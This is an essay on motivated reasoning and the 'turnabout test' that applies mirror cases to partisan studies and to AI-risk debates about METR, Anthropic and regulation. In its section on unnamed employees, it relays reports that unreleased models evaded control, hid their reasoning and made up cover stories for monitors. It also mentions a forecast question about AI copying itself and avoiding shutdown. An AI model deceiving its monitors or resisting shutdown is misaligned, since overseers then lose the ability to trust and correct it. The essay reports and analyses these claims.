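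Some of the pooled experiments are much harder to explain by priors. One tested whether participants would more readily count the same mark on a ballot as a legitimate vote if it favoured their candidate rather than the opponent. Expecting your candidate to win is no reason to read the mark differently. But this result is one of the weakest in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, with a correlation of .041 among 100 people, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was larger, at .366, in a video experiment where people who opposed a protest's cause were more likely to think that the same behaviour fitted the legal definition of intimidation.

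Ditto and colleagues conceded that people who know little about a policy can sensibly rely on a party they trust. Of the 51 experiments, 27 changed the source, often by attributing the same policy to different parties, so their average of .245 probably includes some reasonable use of prior beliefs as well as bias.

Logic puzzles avoid the problem. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on whether it is true, so prior beliefs about the topic cannot justify misjudging an argument's validity. According to Quillette's *The Bias That Divides Us* (2020), liberals find it easier than conservatives to recognise a valid argument that ends "therefore, marijuana should be legal", while conservatives find it easier to recognise one that concludes that no one has the right to end the life of a fetus.

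Paying people to be accurate is a less decisive test. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* describes experiments in which Americans earned or lost money depending on how accurately they judged whether new political messages were true. In one experiment with 592 participants, payment made people better at accepting true messages that went against their politics and rejecting false ones that fit their politics, but a substantial partisan gap remained. So some of the original gap probably came from carelessness or cheering for one's own side. The rest could still reflect honest priors, since someone who sincerely expects a message to be false will bet against it.

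### Checking the prior and rating methods first

A strong prior may itself rest on uneven standards, so it can't by itself show that a changed verdict is unbiased. A reader may have reached 90 per cent confidence by accepting every study that supported their view and picking apart every study that contradicted it. The reader who went from 90 to 95 per cent on two studies that should have cancelled out will be even more suspicious of the next unwelcome result, and will seem more justified. Ditto and colleagues warn that people who judge evidence only by whether it fits their beliefs end up in a closed system that nothing can correct.

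The polar bear is different because people of every party have the same low prior for it and can say where that prior comes from. When a prior depends on politics, the person who holds it should also apply the turnabout test to the evidence behind it. That can take a long time, and few people remember what first persuaded them.

A more practical remedy is to rate a study's methods before seeing its results. In the example, the reader would write down "50 per cent likely to be sound" and use that figure to decide how far to change their view, whichever way the result came out. The reader would still trust the unwelcome study less afterwards, but could no longer count the same suspicion twice. This does not help much if the title or the authors' names give the result away. Some journals avoid that problem with registered reports, where reviewers judge a study's plan before the researchers collect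 the data.

### Mirror cases that differ in more than politics

A verdict can also change because the reversed case doesn't closely match the original, as in the comparison of detecting racism with detecting anti-Americanism. To limit this problem, Ditto and colleagues excluded experiments with loosely matched materials, such as liberal and conservative essays that made substantially different arguments.

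Even Crawford's voluntary prayer space is open to this objection. Muslims are a small minority in the United States, and a liberal might think Muslim pupils have more trouble finding somewhere to pray during the school day. Changing the religion changes the politics of the case, but it also changes whether the pupils belong to a majority. Asking about a country where most pupils are Muslim could separate the two. Liberals who care about minorities should then prefer the Christian space. If they still prefer the Muslim one, their preference needs another explanation.

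Everyday comparisons are usually much looser. Ditto and colleagues mention people who complain that nobody objected when a president from the other party went golfing. The complaint could expose a double standard, but only if the two presidents played about as often and in similar circumstances.

### Whether people know the other side well enough

Building a fair mirror case requires some idea of what the other side believes and why. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed testing this understanding with an ideological Turing test, in which people try to pass as their opponents.

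Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a version in Britain on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. They asked 600 people to each give three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons, without knowing which side the writers were on. A reason written for the other side passed if that side's supporters agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons written by their own side.

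| Writers | Share of reasons that passed |
|---|---|
| Vegans | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 54% |
| Brexit supporters | 64% |
| Brexit opponents | 66% |

Neither side did reliably better on any topic. People who often read about the issue or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass by this measure. The researchers helped the writers a little by removing insults and putting everything in the first person. One writer had described vaccine opponents as "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, and the researchers changed this to "I think I will become magnetic".

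Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports an American version with data from 2019. The researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and half had to pretend to belong to the other one. Another 746 partisans then tried to tell the real statements from the fake ones. They did no better than chance, even though they could earn up to $4 for correct guesses. A statistical model could still detect some difference, and identified about 70 per cent of the statements correctly.

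Econlib describes a less encouraging study from 1972, in which supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War wrote statements for each other. Each group rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it than of those its own side had written. Experimental History also mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

Many people seem to know their opponents' arguments well enough to attempt a mirror case, and they can ask an opponent to check it, much as Brand and colleagues did with their raters. But listing an opponent's reasons is easier than matching the strength of the evidence behind them. None of these experiments tested whether people can match that strength, or whether they can predict their own reaction to a reversed result.

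Even with a perfect mirror case, an observer may not be able to tell why a verdict changed. Mitchell and Tetlock (2025), in *Psychological elitism*, argue that psychologists have no "ground truth" for what drives a judgment, meaning no independent record to check their explanations against. A reader who trusts a study less after an unwelcome result might be protecting a political identity or applying an honest prior, and the ratings could look the same. Mitchell and Tetlock add that psychologists who attribute other people's views to hidden motives rarely show that they are free of such motives themselves.

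They recommend starting from "epistemic parity", which means giving people's own explanations and psychologists' explanations equal consideration until the evidence favours one of them. Jost is among their main targets, but the argument applies equally to Tetlock's own experiments on foreign-policy experts and managers. Under this approach, a person accused of a double standard can respond by stating their prior, saying what it rests on and showing how much the new study changed it.

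## Judging claims about AI risk from allies and opponents

Some researchers and executives fear that advanced AI could escape human control and want legal limits on the most capable systems, while others think the fears are exaggerated and the limits would do more harm than good. These camps don't match the political parties neatly, but people in each can still judge an opponent's evidence more harshly than an ally's.

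In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef describes a test similar to the turnabout test, asking how credible you would find some evidence if it supported the other side. People in AI debates accuse one another of motivated reasoning. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *motivated reasoning confirmation bias and ai risk theory* thinks people dismiss the other side's arguments as obviously bad much more often than those arguments are. There seem to be no published turnabout tests of particular claims about AI risk, so the three mirror cases below are new.

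### When only the name changes

In the 1980s the psychologist Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to drastically cut their nuclear weapons. When told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent called it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 per cent when told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Distrust of the opponent seems to have mattered more than trust in the president, since the figure for Gorbachev was 36 points below that for the analysts and the figure for Reagan only 10 points above it. However, with the analysts' figure already at 80 per cent, Reagan's name could not have added more than 20 points.

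Some of that distrust was reasonable. A Soviet leader is unlikely to propose a treaty that hurts the Soviet Union, so people can infer something about the terms from Gorbachev's name. But a treaty can be good for both countries, and even-handed plans counted as acceptable in the question.

Psychologists call this effect reactive devaluation, and it can also occur between rivals on the same side. Ifat Maoz and colleagues (2002) showed Israelis a peace proposal that Israel had made, and the Israelis rated it lower when they thought it came from Palestinians. Hawkish Israelis also thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people when they believed a dovish Israeli government had written it.

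### When a source deserves different treatment

A reader can have good reasons to trust one source more than another. An evaluator who has studied a company's internal data knows more about its models than a commentator does, though not necessarily more about which laws Congress should pass. A good track record is also a reason for trust, provided the reader counts false alarms and false reassurances for both sides and does not excuse failed predictions as "almost right" only when allies make them.

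The speaker's interests also matter, but people often draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose a reader thinks a new AI model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. The developer then warns that it is dangerous. Because the developer benefits from seeming to have a very powerful product, it would give this warning for 60 of every 100 safe models, as well as for 80 of every 100 dangerous ones. The reader's estimate should rise to 80/140, or 57 per cent.

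Now suppose a warning would cost the developer sales, so the developer would warn about only 40 of every 100 dangerous models and 5 of every 100 safe ones. The estimated chance that a model it warns about is dangerous should then rise to 40/45, or 89 per cent. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because the speaker had much to lose by making them.

The warning doesn't make danger less likely in either case. If a company would issue the same warning whatever the truth, the reader should ignore it and keep the estimated probability of danger at 50 per cent. Silence from a company that likes to warn should reassure people. In the first example, it would lower the estimate to 20/60, or 33 per cent.

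### An evaluation with most of the key evidence removed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If it is, companies and governments may have less time to solve safety problems. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

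In the mirror case, the eleven weeks, the interviews and the redactions stay the same, but METR finds no acceleration. Many readers who worry about AI would suspect a cover-up, and many who dismissed the real finding as uncheckable would point out that outside experts had investigated. The redactions don't justify either reaction, because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it and was free to publish its main conclusions. Readers can't check how METR interpreted that evidence, which is a real loss because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, but the loss is the same for either finding.

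METR's limited access might be a better reason to treat the two findings differently. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A company that wanted to hide acceleration could have withheld its fastest work from METR, so a finding of no acceleration would deserve less trust. Yet Anthropic also had a reason to exaggerate, since it went public within weeks of the assessment and investors like fast progress. A reader who wants to discount one result more than the other should decide which incentive was stronger before learning the result.

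The estimate itself leaves plenty of room for selective reading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

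Sceptics will notice METR's low figure of 1.1, and worried readers can't complain when they bring it up. If METR had put 1.1 in its headline and 2.9 among the alternatives, worried readers would certainly have noticed the 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That guess is much less certain than the acceleration itself, and both sides should treat it that way.

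METR also published something close to a real mirror case on the same day, drawing on the same privileged access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who cites METR on the acceleration but dismisses its judgment about the July models needs to explain why the evaluators were reliable in one case and not in the other.

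Some evidence suggests that METR can judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size and question framing, among other things. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models.

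### Who benefits from regulation

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for companies that develop advanced AI. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the law would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means an industry controls its own regulator, but Sacks was complaining about rules that large companies can afford to follow and startups can't.

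Others shared the suspicion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies may want to protect their market position and block new competitors. On the left, Noah supported regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to design it.

A reader can reverse the source by imagining a small AI company that opposes the law and says the risks are exaggerated. It would save money if the law failed, just as Anthropic might gain if it passed. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's interests should therefore discount the small company's reassurances too. Likewise, a reader who sees greed behind every company that lobbies against regulation should not simply take Amodei at his word. Both kinds of company may well exist, since Nolan (2026) reports in *As AI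 CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* that technology leaders are split over who should regulate advanced AI.

Critics of AI also have interests. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, joshdmay says readers should obviously discount hype from people who profit from it. But joshdmay also thinks that academics and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens are accepting weak arguments against it.

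Readers who discount everyone's motives still have to judge the arguments. Sacks wrote that big companies can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. This would be a serious objection even if Anthropic's greatest admirer had raised it, and people can check it by finding out which models a bill covers and what an audit costs. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. That reply makes the cost problem worse for Amodei's supporters, because a law has to cover small models to address those dangers, and covering them burdens the firms Sacks is worried about.

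### Warnings as admissions and as advertising

A company that calls its own product dangerous may be admitting something it would rather not. VandeHei and Allen lean toward this reading. They conclude, "Maybe we should believe them," after pointing out that most businesses have fought limits on competition, whereas AI companies are now begging for them.

The other reading is that the warning is an advertisement. A model that could threaten humanity must be very capable, which is what investors and business customers want to hear. Both readings can be true, because an executive can sincerely fear a product and still benefit from saying so.

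It helps to look for sacrifices that the company makes alone. A law that slows every developer hurts Anthropic less than slowing down by itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay is better evidence of real concern than an essay, though outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for the reason.

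Readers also need less trust in a warning's source when outsiders can check the warning. In the same week, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Their reaction is evidence about the models' abilities that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

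Someone who quits a job over safety normally gives something up, which makes their concern more credible. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". If it was, the resignation is much weaker evidence about the risks. But the suggestion itself needs evidence. The same would be true if a researcher left a safety organisation to announce that the fears were overblown, and a safety advocate called that departure staged.

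CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks has also said the fear of AI is "becoming a panic". He may be right, but dismissing profitable warnings as marketing and costly ones as theatre can't show that he is, because then no warning could count as evidence. Safety advocates make the same mistake if they dismiss a company's reassurances as public relations but treat its warnings as confessions.

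### Unnamed employees who say the models are unsafe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. According to these sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

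In the reversed version of the story, two dozen unnamed sources tell the same reporter that the models are under control and their worried colleagues are exaggerating. Many people who found the real story convincing would ask who these sources were and whether the company had prompted them to speak.

Anonymity is a relevant difference here. Employees who criticise their company may lose their jobs, so they have a reason to hide their names. A company would usually happily let employees praise its safety openly, so it would be odd for them to insist on anonymity. This isn't decisive, because someone who is relaxed about the risks may not want to say so in front of frightened colleagues. Employees' financial interests also give more reason to doubt their praise than their criticism, at least for those who own shares and would lose money if their company could not sell its best models.

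Readers have other reasons to be careful with this story. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and they may not be typical. Their description of what "many employees" believe is also different from a survey of those employees. And calm insiders make less of a news story, so readers will hear from worried ones more often, even if most insiders are calm.

The two claims also need different amounts of evidence. An employee who watched a model evade its monitors once has seen enough to say that it can happen, but would need to see more than one instance of good behavior to establish that a model is safe. So a specific report of a failure should usually count for more than a general assurance, but vague dread should not count for more than vague confidence.

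The companies' replies didn't fully match either side's expectations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. Amodei later confirmed part of the story under his own name, including the delays. Readers can give that part more weight than claims that rest only on unnamed sources.

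### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

Tetlock has helped bring the two sides of this debate together. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded, published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI experts, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They discussed their disagreements and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

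The concerned participants and the sceptics did not move much closer together. At the end, the typical concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find evidence that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

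With priors this far apart, the two groups can treat new evidence identically and still seem biased. Suppose both see a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. By Bayes's rule, the concerned group's estimate should rise from 20 to 71 per cent and the sceptical group's from 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, although neither group has applied a double standard. It is therefore better to compare the factor by which each group's odds changed than to compare their final estimates.

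Choosing the questions in advance also stops people from rejecting a measure once they see which side it helps, but they first have to agree on one. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a later pilot survey that the institute also wrote up, had to define AI progress for its forecasters. Earlier researchers had often measured how well a model predicts text, but this misses improvements from later stages of training. The survey instead defined progress by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the economic value of different models. This covers more of what matters, though people could still disagree about what the panel would decide. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much results can depend on such choices.

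### Language models as judges

People now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to grade essays and evaluate arguments, and researchers can run reversals on these models too. Unlike a person, a model can judge each version in a separate session with no memory of the other, so researchers can look for a double standard in a single judge instead of comparing groups of people.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which 14 models chose between literary texts, giving 17,596 responses. The models saw the texts without labels, with correct labels, or with AI-written texts labelled as human. They chose the AI-written texts 25.8 percentage points more often when the label wrongly credited a human than when it was correct. They also changed their reasons, praising a feature under one label and criticising it under another. In Tetlock's experiment on detecting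 unconscious attitudes, managers similarly changed their objections when the technology's target changed.

The effects were far smaller in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where models rated how much they agreed with written statements. Attributing a statement to a language model, rather than giving no source, lowered agreement by 0.85 per cent for Mistral, 0.53 per cent for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 per cent for Grok 2. OpenAI's o3-mini instead agreed slightly more when a statement had any stated source, human or AI. The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two studies, because a slight preference can change a judge's choice between two texts of similar quality but barely moves a score on a rating scale.

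AI companies have used political reversals to test their own models. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as for an essay defending each party's health policy. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94 per cent of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 on 66 per cent. OpenAI had published a related test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts covering 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.

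The method is still current, although those models are now out of date. Both companies had an interest in looking fair, and Anthropic used a Claude model as the main judge. Anthropic did rank a competitor's model above its own, which makes the result a little more believable. Even a perfect score would not show that a model judges evidence well, because a model could get one by writing equally persuasive essays for a well-supported claim and a baseless one.
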